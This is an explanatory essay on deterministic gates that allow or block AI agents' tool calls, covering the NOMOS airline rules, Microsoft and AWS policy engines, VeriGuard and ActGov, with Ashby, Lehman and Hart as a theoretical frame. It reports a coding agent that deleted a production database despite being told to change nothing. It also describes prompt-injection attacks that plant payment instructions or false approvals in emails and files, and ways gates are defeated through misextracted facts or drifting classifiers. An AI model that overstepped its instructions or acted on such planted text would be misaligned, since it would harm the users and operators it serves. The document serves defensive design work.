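# Where adaptation goes when an AI enforcement layer is kept fixed

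## What a fixed enforcement layer is, and what can still change around it

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that acts by calling software tools, for example to send a payment, delete a file or change a booking. Each action is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the number of the booking to change. Companies want their agents to follow company policy, and the easiest method is to write the policy into the model's instructions and rely on the model to comply. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, a survey of enforcement methods, Baracaldo (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

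A gate is the stricter method. It is a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools and allows or blocks each tool call according to written rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a gate works because a language model cannot act on the outside world directly. The model's output has to pass through the software that runs the tools, so a check at that point still works when the model has made a mistake or followed commands that an attacker planted in a document.

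A fixed gate can sit inside a system that changes a lot. Makers of gates stress that a gate does not depart from its rules, but people rewrite those rules when they turn out to be wrong, often with the help of language models.

### One rule at an airline

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a gate on a customer-service agent for a simulated airline from the public benchmark τ²-bench. The agent can look up, book, change and cancel reservations under a policy document that includes the rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Software can check this rule against booking data, so it belongs at the strict end of Baracaldo's scale of policies. She places demands such as preventing sycophancy, for which nobody has a deterministic test, at the fuzzy end.

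The rule that enforces the sentence has five parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 |
| Type | FORBIDDEN |
| Tool it guards | `update_reservation_flights` |
| Condition | `cabin_is_basic_economy` |
| Source | the policy sentence, word for word |

A FORBIDDEN rule blocks the guarded tool while its condition is true. The gate's other rule type, PRECONDITION, blocks the tool until its condition becomes true, for example until the customer has confirmed the change. A compiler used a language model to produce the rule from the policy document, but the gate applies the rule without one.

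Suppose a customer with a basic-economy ticket asks to fly a day later. The agent looks up the reservation, and the airline's system returns its details, including the cabin. The gate copies those details into a store of facts, which are the values that the rules test. Only the results of real tool calls and the customer's own messages can add to the store. If the agent says the ticket is business class, whether on its own or by repeating a malicious document, the store does not change.

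The agent then proposes a call to `update_reservation_flights` with the reservation number. The gate finds the rules that guard this tool and evaluates their conditions against the facts. Here `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true, so the gate blocks the call before it runs. The agent receives an error that names the rule and quotes the policy sentence, so it can explain the refusal or try something else. The refusal is also logged. If the cabin had been business class, the call would have gone through unless another rule blocked it. Yu and colleagues replayed 1,801 calls and measured an average of three microseconds per decision.

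When a fact is missing, a PRECONDITION rule blocks the call by default, while a FORBIDDEN rule lets it pass without warning. So the choice between the two types also determines whether the gate tends to make false blocks (refusing legitimate actions) or false allows (letting forbidden ones through).

The gate greatly reduced policy violations in the airline tests. Without it, an agent running on a fairly small open model broke the policy in 234 of 353 calls that changed something, or 66.3%. With it, 3 of the 116 such calls that went through were violations. But the basic-economy rule is faulty. The airline's policy lets a basic-economy customer move to a better cabin on the same flights, and the rule blocks this because it guards the whole tool that changes both flights and cabins. In a sample of refusals that Yu and colleagues examined, all 15 by this rule were of attempts to change only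 the cabin. At least four of them were false blocks. Most of the others ran into further requirements that the gate does not encode, such as how the agent had presented the price.

A second set of rules, written by hand, contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not expose it. The handwritten set was also used to measure violations, so the mistake affected the headline figure. Without the ten cabin changes that broke no other rule, the violation rate before the gate would be 63.5%. That hardly alters the case for the gate, but the gate will refuse the same legitimate upgrade for every customer until somebody edits the rule.

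### Three meanings of "fixed"

Three different properties go under the name "fixed", and a system can have one without the others.

A gate is deterministic if it always gives the same decision for the same rules and inputs. AWS promises that Cedar, its open-source language for writing authorization rules, gives identical requests identical decisions regardless of the order in which the software evaluates the rules. But the inputs can include more than the request, such as the date. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, so the same request could be approved on day 89 but would be denied on day 91, even though the rules haven't changed.

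A gate is non-agentic if it pursues no goal. The airline gate compares a stored value with a condition and returns a result. If the agent achieves the forbidden outcome through some other tool, the gate does nothing to stop it. Determinism alone does not make a program non-agentic. A chess program with no randomness always plays the same move in a given position, but it still searches for moves that win.

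A gate is unchanging if nobody ever edits its rules. This too is separate from determinism. Once its developers stop training it, a language model is unchanging, but it may still give different answers to the same question. Yu and colleagues ran their model five times on the same policy document and took a majority vote, because its output varied even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

Gates in practical use generally have the first two properties and lack the third. AWS gives an example from an online shop. A rule lets an agent apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition products. An editor then adds a condition to the exception, so that it covers limited-edition products only in quantities above 200. This loosens the rule, even though an extra condition looks like a tightening, because the exception now applies less often. An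 order for 73 limited-edition items, which the gate used to block, now goes through, although the software that evaluates the rules has not changed, pursues no goal, and makes decisions that anyone can reproduce. A maker's guarantee of determinism therefore applies to only one version of the rules at a time.

### The gates that Microsoft and Amazon released

Both companies released gates of this kind between late 2025 and the end of 2026. Each gate is built around a policy engine, the software that evaluates rules written in a formal language.

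Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the policy engine intercepts every action before it runs and nearly always decides in under a tenth of a millisecond. Developers can write the rules in Cedar, in a similar language called Rego, or in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision from the week before the release, rules out using a language model anywhere in the allow-or-deny decision, on the ground that such decisions have to be testable and must not depend on "model mood". *ADR 0004* also acknowledges the drawback that any reasoning that requires a careful reading of free text has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the rules or review a trial run to see what the rules would have done.

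Other parts of the toolkit do change. It gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1,000 that changes with the agent's behaviour, and it includes a classifier meant to detect when somebody has hijacked an agent's goal. If a rule requires a score above some threshold, the same agent may pass on Monday and fail on Friday even though nobody has edited the rule.

In June 2026 Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification, which becomes the toolkit's policy layer. It defines eight points at which a gate can check an agent, from startup to shutdown, including just before a tool call. At each point the program that runs the agent sends a snapshot of the situation, and the policy engine returns a verdict. In Microsoft's worked example, the engine denies an email agent's attempt to write to someone outside the company. Other verdicts let an action proceed with a warning, send it to a human approver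 or alter it, for instance by redacting private data. If the software itself fails, the verdict is to deny.

The snapshot can come with annotations, which are labels or scores from classifiers, language models or outside services. These limit the promise of determinism. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* promises the same verdict when the rule file, snapshot, operating mode and "dispatcher outputs" are the same, and those outputs include whatever the annotating models return. So although a language model may not issue the verdict, it may supply the value that determines it. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) even counts language-model judges as part of "deterministic control logic". That is too generous, because a rule that denies any action a model labels unsafe is deterministic only after the model has made the important judgement,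 which is whether the action is safe.

Amazon's counterpart is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Sarthak Handa and Vivek Bhadauria of Amazon Web Services (AWS) covered it in a conference session at the end of 2025, *Keep Your Agents Out of Trouble with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, and it became generally available on 3 March 2026. It attaches Cedar rules to the gateway that the agent uses to reach its tools. Unlike the airline gate, which allows any action that no rule blocks, Amazon's blocks every action unless a rule permits it. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The gateway also hides tools from the model if the current rules would always deny them. None of these controls apply when the agent reaches a tool by another route.

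AWS also distinguishes facts by where they come from. A customer's membership tier arrives in a login token, which the model cannot alter. The quantity in an order comes from the model's tool call. A rule can set limits on that quantity, but the call alone doesn't show whether the customer asked for 50 items or the model invented the number.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon announced another service, AWS Greenlight, whose enforcement engine also runs outside the agent's environment. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* reports that Delta Air Lines is working with it on flight rebooking, a use similar to the airline example above. Greenlight is meant to derive its rules from a company's business processes, its security policies and the past behaviour of its agents, according to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. Enforcement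 stays deterministic, but the record of agent behaviour used to derive the rules grows every day.

### Where change gets in

The alternative to such gates is an adaptive enforcer, an enforcement layer in which a model judges each case instead of applying fixed rules. Baracaldo calls such mechanisms "soft", in contrast to "hard", deterministic ones, because their results vary by chance and carry no guarantee.

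With a fixed gate, adaptation has to happen somewhere else. In the case of the faulty basic-economy rule, somebody first has to notice that customers are losing upgrades the policy entitles them to. The log of blocked calls helps with that, but it doesn't help find false allows, because the gate didn't block them.

Someone with authority then has to decide whether to rewrite the rule or make an exception. Exceptions can be very informal, such as a user clicking "always allow". In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial use and found that 14 let people set written policies and 15 prompt the user to approve actions as they come up. Each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and they found no principled mechanism for narrowing it again.

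A model may draft the new rule. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that converts plain language into Cedar. The draft then needs a check, such as a comparison of old and new rules like the one that exposed the loosened discount, or a repeat of the tests that revealed the problem. Finally, the new version has to reach the gates already running. In the format that Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* documents, a rule file can inherit from parent files, including files at a web address, so one edit to a parent can change the rules of every agent whose file inherits from it. The facts can also change without anyone editing a rule, when a trust score moves or a developer retrains a classifier.

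Adaptation can therefore happen in at least six places: the facts, the detection of failures, the rule authors and their exceptions, the drafting tools, the checks and the distribution. People can do all of this work slowly and on paper. Models can also do much of it, and a company that uses them might replace its rules so often, and with so little review, that the gate's predictability matters little. The question is whether the update process around a fixed gate carries the same risks as an adaptive enforcer, or whether it is slower, makes changes that people can more easily read and whose effects they can more easily foresee, and has an identifiable person who answers for those changes.

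## Why a fixed gate needs a process for changing its rules

The airline's faulty rule gives wrong answers because it treats two different requests as the same. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), worked out the general form of this problem in the 1950s. He also described a remedy, in which a second, slower process adjusts the fast one.

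### The law of requisite variety

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents regulation as a game based on a table of outcomes. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. A disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and the regulator wins if the outcome is acceptable. Ashby's theorem requires only that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gave the same response would get a different outcome for each disturbance.

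On that condition, the number of distinct outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With 12 kinds of disturbance and 3 responses, for example, each outcome can cover at most 3 of the 12 rows, because it can appear only once in each column. Every row must have an outcome, so there must be at least 4 different outcomes. Choosing differently among the same 3 responses can't reduce that number to 3, but adding a fourth response might.

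Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

In the example, that is about 3.58 bits minus 1.58 bits, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

As Ashby points out, the law is a fact about tables, so no experiment or invention could overturn it. But it applies to a real regulator only where its condition holds. A simple gate, which can only allow or block, breaks that condition because blocking has the same outcome for every tool call, which is that nothing runs. In Ashby's looser version for such cases, if each outcome occurs *k* times in a column, the minimum number of distinct outcomes falls to the number of disturbances divided by the product of *k* and the number of responses. A gate could therefore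 reduce all outcomes to one by blocking everything, which would prevent all harm and all work. So the law alone does not prove that a gate with two responses must fail.

Ashby also argued that how well a regulator can regulate is limited by how much information it can take in. The basic-economy rule checks only the cabin on the existing booking, so it gives the same answer to a request for a later flight and a request for a better cabin, and that answer is wrong for one of them. Separating the two requests requires a rule with another condition, which the gate cannot add.

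### Why regulation in two stages can pay off

The extra condition has to come from whoever makes the gate. Ashby treats the maker of a regulator as another regulator, because making a machine that works means selecting it from all the machines that don't. He uses an example to show why this can save effort, even though it may look like solving the same problem twice.

A laboratory water bath needs a temperature correction 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Each correction is a choice between warmer and cooler, which is one bit. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of choices, the builder gets about 36 times that much regulation in a year. Similarly, twenty men cannot adjust the controls in two thousand rooms for every change in the weather, but they may be able to maintain two thousand air conditioners. Each air conditioner senses the temperature of its own room, so the mechanics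 never have to handle that information.

Rule writers are in the mechanics' position. The airline gate reads booking data that its rule writers never see. But the saving Ashby calculates depends on disturbances continuing to come from the same small set. When a new kind of request arrives, the old design may not cover it, and the work returns to the mechanics. If new kinds arrive faster than twenty people can deal with them, the two-stage arrangement fails as well.

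### The fast loop and the slow loop

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby described how a system could revise its own settings. He contrasted it with an autopilot that keeps an aircraft level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the autopilot increases every roll and "would persist in its wrong action to the very end". Ashby's alternative, which he called an ultrastable system, changes its settings when things go badly enough and stops changing them once things go well.

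Ashby built one, the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet that sent currents to the other units and moved in response to theirs. The connection settings determined whether the magnets returned to the centre after a push or swung further away. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees off centre, a relay moved a switch to its next position, which changed the settings. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, with values he took from a table of random numbers, so there were 390,625 combinations. In a test with one unit, he reversed a connection by hand and the magnet swung away from the centre, but the first new setting brought it back. After he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

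*Ultrastable System*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, quotes Ashby's 1960 definition, which describes two feedback loops. The first runs continuously between the system and its environment. The second works "intermittently and at a much slower order of speed", and changes the settings only when what Ashby calls the essential variables, such as an animal's body temperature, go outside their limits.

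A gate and its update process fit this scheme fairly well:

| | Homeostat | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast loop | Magnets push one another towards the centre | The gate allows or blocks each tool call, and the agent reacts |
| Settings | Switch positions | Rules |
| Quantity to keep within bounds | Angle of the magnet | Harm done and legitimate work refused |
| Trigger | A swing of about 45 degrees | A complaint, an incident or a review |
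| Slow loop | A relay moves the switch | People and models rewrite the rule |

The airline gate is like the wrongly connected autopilot unless it has an update process that lets it recover. But the homeostat's relay trips automatically, while a forbidden action that gets past a gate may not trigger an update. The timing of the trigger also matters. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby notes that an animal has to change its behaviour before its essential variables reach the limits of survival. An agent that deletes a production database may cause irreparable damage in a single step, and the slow loop can then only help prevent future deletions.

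The two slow loops also differ in how changes are chosen. The homeostat's switch has no aims and steps through random values until it reaches one that works. The people who rewrite a gate's rules can choose a sensible rule at the first attempt, but they have aims of their own and can be hurried, mistaken or dishonest.

Another of Ashby's experiments shows how a setting can stop working even though nobody has touched it. He joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and its settings changed until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because the new settings depended on the fibre. A gate's rules can likewise depend on circumstances that nobody wrote down.

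### Why rules go out of date

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, found the same dependence in ordinary software. His work began with a 1968 study of programming at IBM. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013) reproduces the 1974 wording of his law of continuing change: a system in use keeps changing until replacing it becomes cheaper. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996), Lehman restricts the law to programs that solve a problem or run an application in the real world. Such a program needs continual adaptation, or it becomes "progressively less satisfactory".

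Lehman argues that a finite program can't cover an infinite world, so programmers have to build in assumptions about the parts they leave out. Some of those assumptions become false as the world changes. Installing the program speeds this up, because people change how they work once they have it. The same could easily happen around a gate as customers learn which requests the agent refuses and rephrase them, the company adds new tools, and developers replace the agent's model with one that solves the same task in different steps.

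The evidence for the law was thin when Lehman named it. Critics objected that he had described the habits of people at one company in the 1970s, and that training might change those habits. Lehman replied that he had since examined other systems, but conceded that there were only about five, with some twenty data points in the best case, and that he had relied heavily on intuition in calling the pattern a law. The law also gives no rate of change. IBM's operating system had thousands of modules, while the airline gate has ten rules and might go a long time without an edit. It is probably safer to treat the law as a reason to expect changes than as a prediction of how many there will be.

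Under another of his laws, a program grows more complex with each revision unless somebody works to simplify it. Rules may likewise become hard to follow once there are twenty of them and their exceptions have exceptions.

### Who may change the rules

Ashby and Lehman explain why changes come, but not who has the right to make them. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that question for legal systems in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he distinguishes rules that impose duties from rules that confer powers, including the power to create or change duties.

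According to EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart*, Hart grants that a small and stable society could live by duties alone. In a larger one, people would disagree about what the rules were, would have no way to adapt them, and would struggle to settle whether someone had broken them. Hart's remedy for each problem is a type of secondary rule, meaning a rule about rules. Rules of recognition identify which rules are valid, rules of change specify how to enact and repeal them, and rules of adjudication provide procedures for deciding whether someone has violated them. According to a passage quoted in *The Meaning of Law in The Concept of Law*, secondary rules cover how people may introduce, eliminate and vary the primary rules.

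The basic-economy rule is a primary rule, and a gate also needs secondary rules for which version of the rule file is in force, who may edit it and how, and who decides whether a refusal was a mistake. If a company has no written rule of change, its rule in practice is that anyone with the password can edit the file.

A theft in 2016 showed what can happen when a system's process for changing its rules is too slow to use. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain, or ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it. By the end of May, investors had put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund. The program paid out a departing member's share before it set that member's balance to zero, and the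 attacker's program kept requesting the payment before the balance changed. About 3.6 million ether left the fund while every computer on the network executed the code exactly as written.

The members could vote to move the money to a new program, but a proposal had to stay open for at least two weeks, and the theft took hours. Luckily, another provision of the code kept the stolen ether where it was for 27 days. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software for the whole network, which moved the DAO's money, including the stolen part, to a program from which investors could withdraw it. The change took effect on 20 July, after most of the network had adopted the software. A minority refused because they thought nobody should be able to rewrite the ledger, and they kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

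The people who wrote and ran Ethereum, the platform beneath the DAO, changed the result without editing the DAO's code, although the DAO's rules gave them no such role. The company that runs a gate has the same power over it, since it can alter the policy engine or disconnect the gate. The Ethereum developers had to persuade thousands of others in public, and those who disagreed could keep the old version, but a company can usually switch off its own gate without asking anybody.

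### Two views of what the separation achieves

Everyone in this debate accepts that rules have to change. They disagree about whether it helps to keep the changing apart from the enforcing.

Nathan Schneider, who writes about the governance of online communities, recalls in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that he and his collaborators once wanted these communities to run on a deterministic base program that carries out whatever the members decide. People could still argue, vote and use judgement, but in places where others could see them do it. On Reddit, for instance, moderators agree on a policy among themselves and a program called Automod applies it. Schneider thought that without a strict base layer, power would drift to the people who know how to run the servers.

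Beren, a writer on AI alignment, makes a similar argument about the values of advanced AI. Never changing those values could lock in a mistake, but letting them change freely could cause them to drift until nobody recognises them. Beren proposes fixing a small set of constraints and letting everything else develop within them. Among the makers of gates, Microsoft comes closest to this view because it keeps language models out of the verdict and leaves the interpretation of free text to drafting and review.

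The opposing view is that when a gate's rules are handwritten, "the bottleneck simply moves from the model to the policy engineer", as Yu and colleagues write. A gate also lacks the judgement to correct a bad rule. While Yu and colleagues were building their compiler, a model turned the instruction to authenticate users before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. The blocked tools included the two that log users in, so nobody could have logged in. Yu and colleagues still favour gates, but propose drafting and checking the rules automatically.

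Baracaldo leaves laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation out of her working definition of policy, because a machine cannot enforce them until somebody has broken them down into specific requirements. Much of the judgement about what the law demands therefore happens before the gate makes any decision, which is another reason to look at the rule writers.

Schneider has reluctantly moved towards this second view. He now thinks that clear rules encourage people to violate their spirit, and that complicated deterministic systems may give more power to the technical experts they were meant to restrain. He suggests trying an AI agent that interprets a community's constitution in plain language, perhaps with a supermajority vote that can override it. But he also suspects that AI in governance mostly shifts work to the people who manage the bots, so his alternative may also have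 a bottleneck.

Separating rule changes from the gate helps only if the changes go through the separate process. If users can widen an agent's permissions by clicking "always allow", or a retrained classifier can alter the facts the gate relies on, much of the adaptation bypasses that process. Somebody also has to notice failures, because control systems in general, as Beren observes, need a way to sense deviations before they can correct them. The reviewers then have to catch enough bad rules to justify leaving known faults in place while they work, and it should be clear who is legally responsible for what they approve.

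Defenders of the opposing view have to do more than give examples of bad rules, because an enforcer that judges each case makes mistakes too. They have to show that rule writers' mistakes are as frequent, as damaging or as hard to find as the enforcer's. The basic-economy rule could support either side. Its mistake affects every customer, but every refusal traces back to one rule, so an editor knows what to fix. An adaptive enforcer might let half of those customers through but leave no single line to correct. The two arrangements may also differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. A malicious document that fools an adaptive enforcer does its damage at once. To do damage through a fixed gate's rules, the document has to reach the person or model that drafts them, and the resulting rule has to get past whoever checks it.

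## Learned classifiers that supply the facts a rule tests

Reviewing every rule edit doesn't fully control what a gate does, because the facts the rules test can also change. Some facts are plain records, such as the cabin on a booking. Others come from a learned classifier, which is a model trained to turn raw input into a label or a score. A gate might have the rule "block if the risk score exceeds 0.8", but what that rule blocks depends on which classifier produces the score.

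### A fixed rule applied to a learned score

The decision has two steps. First, the classifier turns a description of the action, *x*, into a score between 0 and 1. Call this score *f<sub>v</sub>(x)*, where *v* is the version of the classifier. The rule then compares the score with the threshold:

block *x* if *f<sub>v</sub>(x)* > 0.8

The comparison always works the same way, but when developers retrain the classifier, *v* changes, and so does the set of actions that score above 0.8. The rule file stays identical, so comparing the versions from before and after would not reveal the change.

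A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000,000 actions a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The threshold stays at 0.8 while the developers replace version 1 of the classifier with version 2.

| Per day (invented figures) | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |
| Harmful actions let through (false allows) | 100 | 200 |
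| Legitimate actions blocked (false blocks) | 9,990 (1%) | 2,997 (0.3%) |
| All blocked actions | 10,890 | 3,797 |
| Share of blocked actions that were harmful | 8.3% | 21.1% |

Version 2 blocks 6,993 fewer legitimate actions a day but lets through 100 more harmful ones. That is a good trade only if a harmful action does less damage than about 70 false blocks. A company whose agents send newsletters might welcome the new version, while one whose agents pay invoices might not. Raising the threshold could have had a similar effect, but somebody would have had to propose that edit and somebody else might have objected, whereas retraining required no edit.

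The totals also don't show which actions are affected. Version 2 could miss 200 harmful actions that version 1 caught, while catching all 100 that version 1 missed. A customer whose requests always went through may start getting refusals even though false blocks have fallen by 70%.

### Bot scores at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, sells a widely used product that works this way. It scores each request by how likely it is to come from a person rather than a bot, meaning an automated program. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, the scores run from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly a person). A machine-learning model produces most of them. Customers write firewall rules that block, challenge or allow requests according to the score. For example, a customer might block everything below 30, since Cloudflare labels scores from 2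 to 29 "likely automated".

Cloudflare says that updates to the model do not change customers' rules but can shift the scores, so it advises customers to review the rules that use those scores from time to time.

Cloudflare's *Machine Learning models* lists nine versions between early 2019 and the second quarter of 2025. Version 4 corrected inaccurate scores for some Firefox builds, and version 6 significantly improved the scoring of traffic from Android apps. A site that blocked low scores would presumably have treated some of those visitors differently after each update. The meaning of a score can also change. In May 2025 Cloudflare began giving a score of 2 to requests caught by its anomaly detector, so a rule that blocked only a score of 1 would let them through. *Bot scores* lists the score for these requests as 1, so a customer who read both pages could not be sure which number to use.

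In August 2026 Cloudflare went further and began to retrain the model continuously, with no version for customers to choose. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, Pope argues that a deterministic detector stays fixed, so attackers can send it automated probes, get a clear yes or no each time, and eventually work out its limits. If the detector keeps changing, what they learn soon becomes useless.

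This argument is good when an attacker can disguise the fact being tested, such as whether a visitor is human, but much weaker when the attacker can't alter the fact. Someone who knows the airline's basic-economy rule perfectly still can't change the cabin recorded in the booking system, so the airline would gain nothing by making that rule unpredictable.

Cloudflare first runs each new version of the model alongside the current one on live traffic, without affecting visitors, and holds it back if it would score real people worse. Version 2 in the invented example would pass that test easily. Pope also mentions precision, the share of flagged requests that come from bots, and recall, the share of bot requests that the model flags. Version 2 raises precision from 8.3% to 21.1% but lowers recall from 90% to 80%, so whether Cloudflare released it would depend on which measure the company cared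 about more. Customers who receive updates automatically take no part in that choice.

### The outage of 18 November 2025

A score can also go wrong when nobody has retrained the model. On 18 November 2025, an unrelated database change disrupted much of Cloudflare's network for about three hours and caused some customers' bot rules to block human visitors. Cloudflare (2025) called the outage its worst since 2019.

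The bot-score model used about 60 features, which are individual traits of a request. Every five minutes, Cloudflare's systems rebuilt the file that listed these features and sent it to every machine in the network. Cloudflare updated the file this often because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the access permissions in the database that supplied the list, to get finer control over what each database user could do. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. It had access to only one database until the change also gave it access to a second, which held the underlying tables, so it returned duplicates. The number of rows more than doubled, and the file exceeded the software's limit of 200 features.

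At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites, to a new one. The new proxy could not handle the oversized file and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running, but it failed to compute bot scores and gave all traffic a score of zero. Customers with rules that blocked bots therefore blocked many legitimate visitors. Customers on the old proxy whose rules did not use the score saw no effect.

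Those rules worked as written. In Cloudflare's documentation a score of 0 means "not computed", but 0 is also less than 30, so a rule that blocks every score below 30 treats an unscored visitor as a certain bot. A customer could have written an exception for 0, but it would have let every bot through during the outage. The airline gate's rule writers must also choose whether to block or allow when a fact is missing.

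The outage caused the opposite kind of error in Cloudflare's email filter. The filter temporarily lost access to a source of reputation data on internet addresses and became worse at detecting spam, although Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers.

The fault was hard to diagnose because engineers were applying the permission change to the database cluster gradually. Each rebuild produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the cluster ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence.

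| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:37 | Engineers focus on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place and most traffic flows normally |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

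A customer who searched their own rule history for the cause would not have found it. The rules depended on a file that changed every five minutes, and the file depended on a query the customer had never seen. Among other reforms, Cloudflare promised to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks user input.

### Models inside agent gates

Gates for AI agents can depend on models in the same way, and the dependence is sometimes hard to spot. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification accepts labels from models, and other designs use a model to extract the facts from text.

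*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate whose rules come with a mathematical proof. A language model turns a security request, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, into a short Python program and writes conditions for the program's inputs and results. Software then tests the program and tries to prove that whenever the inputs meet their conditions, the results meet theirs. If the proof fails, the model revises the program and the software tries again.

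The finished program is ordinary code that returns "allow" or "deny", but it needs inputs, such as a list of the email's recipients. While the agent is running, a second use of a language model fills in these values from the agent's instructions, its output and any other available context. The instructions for writing the program forbid the program from extracting the values with ordinary text-handling code. Miculicich and colleagues chose this design because the agent's data may have no fixed structure, and code for processing it could be too inflexible.

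The proof therefore covers only the second half of the decision, the program's check. Suppose an agent is about to email two colleagues and one outsider, and the model leaves the outsider off the list of recipients it gives the program. The program finds that both remaining addresses belong to the company and correctly returns "allow", so the email is sent to the outsider as well.

With VeriGuard in place, no attack in a security benchmark succeeded with any of the four language models tested. But the attacks targeted the agents, so this result doesn't show how easily someone could fool the model that fills in the inputs. On another benchmark, which tests whether a web agent respects limits on what particular users may do, accuracy ranged from 95.1% to 97.2% depending on the language model. The language model also wrote the rules in that test, so the results don't show how much of the difference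 came from the inputs. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that combining a model for interpretation with fixed code for the rules may not be enough against sophisticated attacks.

A newer design makes the dependence easier to see. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, sort facts into three levels according to how the gate obtains them:

| Level | How the gate obtains the fact | Example |
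|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directly from structured data | Whether the task permits this tool |
| 2 | A language model reads text and picks from a fixed list of values | Where an argument of the tool call came from |
| 3 | By combining other facts with "and", "or" and "not" | Whether the destination is trusted |

Before anyone deploys the rules, a program called a solver searches every combination of these values for one in which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the rules go back for revision. As with VeriGuard, this guarantee depends on the values being correct.

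The level 2 example is the most important fact in many attacks. If an attacker hides an instruction to pay a certain account in an email, the gate's decision should depend on whether the account number came from the user or from the email. Zhang and colleagues' gate does not need a model to recognise malicious instructions, which they present as an advantage, but it does need one to recognise where the account number came from. If the model gets this wrong, the gate may approve the payment even if the proof of its rules is flawless.

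Still, restricting the model to a short list of answers limits what a planted instruction can achieve. AgentDojo is a public benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. No attack in its test set succeeded against ActGov with any of four agent models. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded. The labels also let a reviewer list every fact that could change when somebody replaces the language model, which is difficult with VeriGuard because a model supplies all the inputs.

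### Admitting only structured facts

The obvious remedy is to avoid using learned models to supply facts. NOMOS, the system behind the airline gate, does this by taking facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims.

Yu and colleagues tested this restriction on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One rule allows payments only to recipients the user has named or who already appear in the account's history. One attack designed to defeat the rules used planted text claiming that the account holder had approved the payment and that the recipient was known. Without the gate, this attack succeeded in 50 of 144 trials. With the gate, the agent still tried to use the attacker's account or password in 61 trials, and the gate blocked every attempt.

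The restriction also blocks legitimate work. One user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the recipient's account number appears only in that file. The gate blocks the payment, just as it would block one to an account number that an attacker had planted there.

How much this costs depends on the job. AgentDojo has four groups of tasks, which it calls suites:

| Suite | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Legitimate tasks done, no gate | Legitimate tasks done, gate |
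|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance. The loss in Slack leaves the agent almost useless, and most of it came from repairing a single rule. The original rule was supposed to block messages and invitations to unknown recipients, but it checked only an argument called "recipient". Several Slack tools take a channel or a user instead, so the rule never blocked anything for those tools. With the original rule, the agent completed 57.1% of its legitimate tasks, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded.

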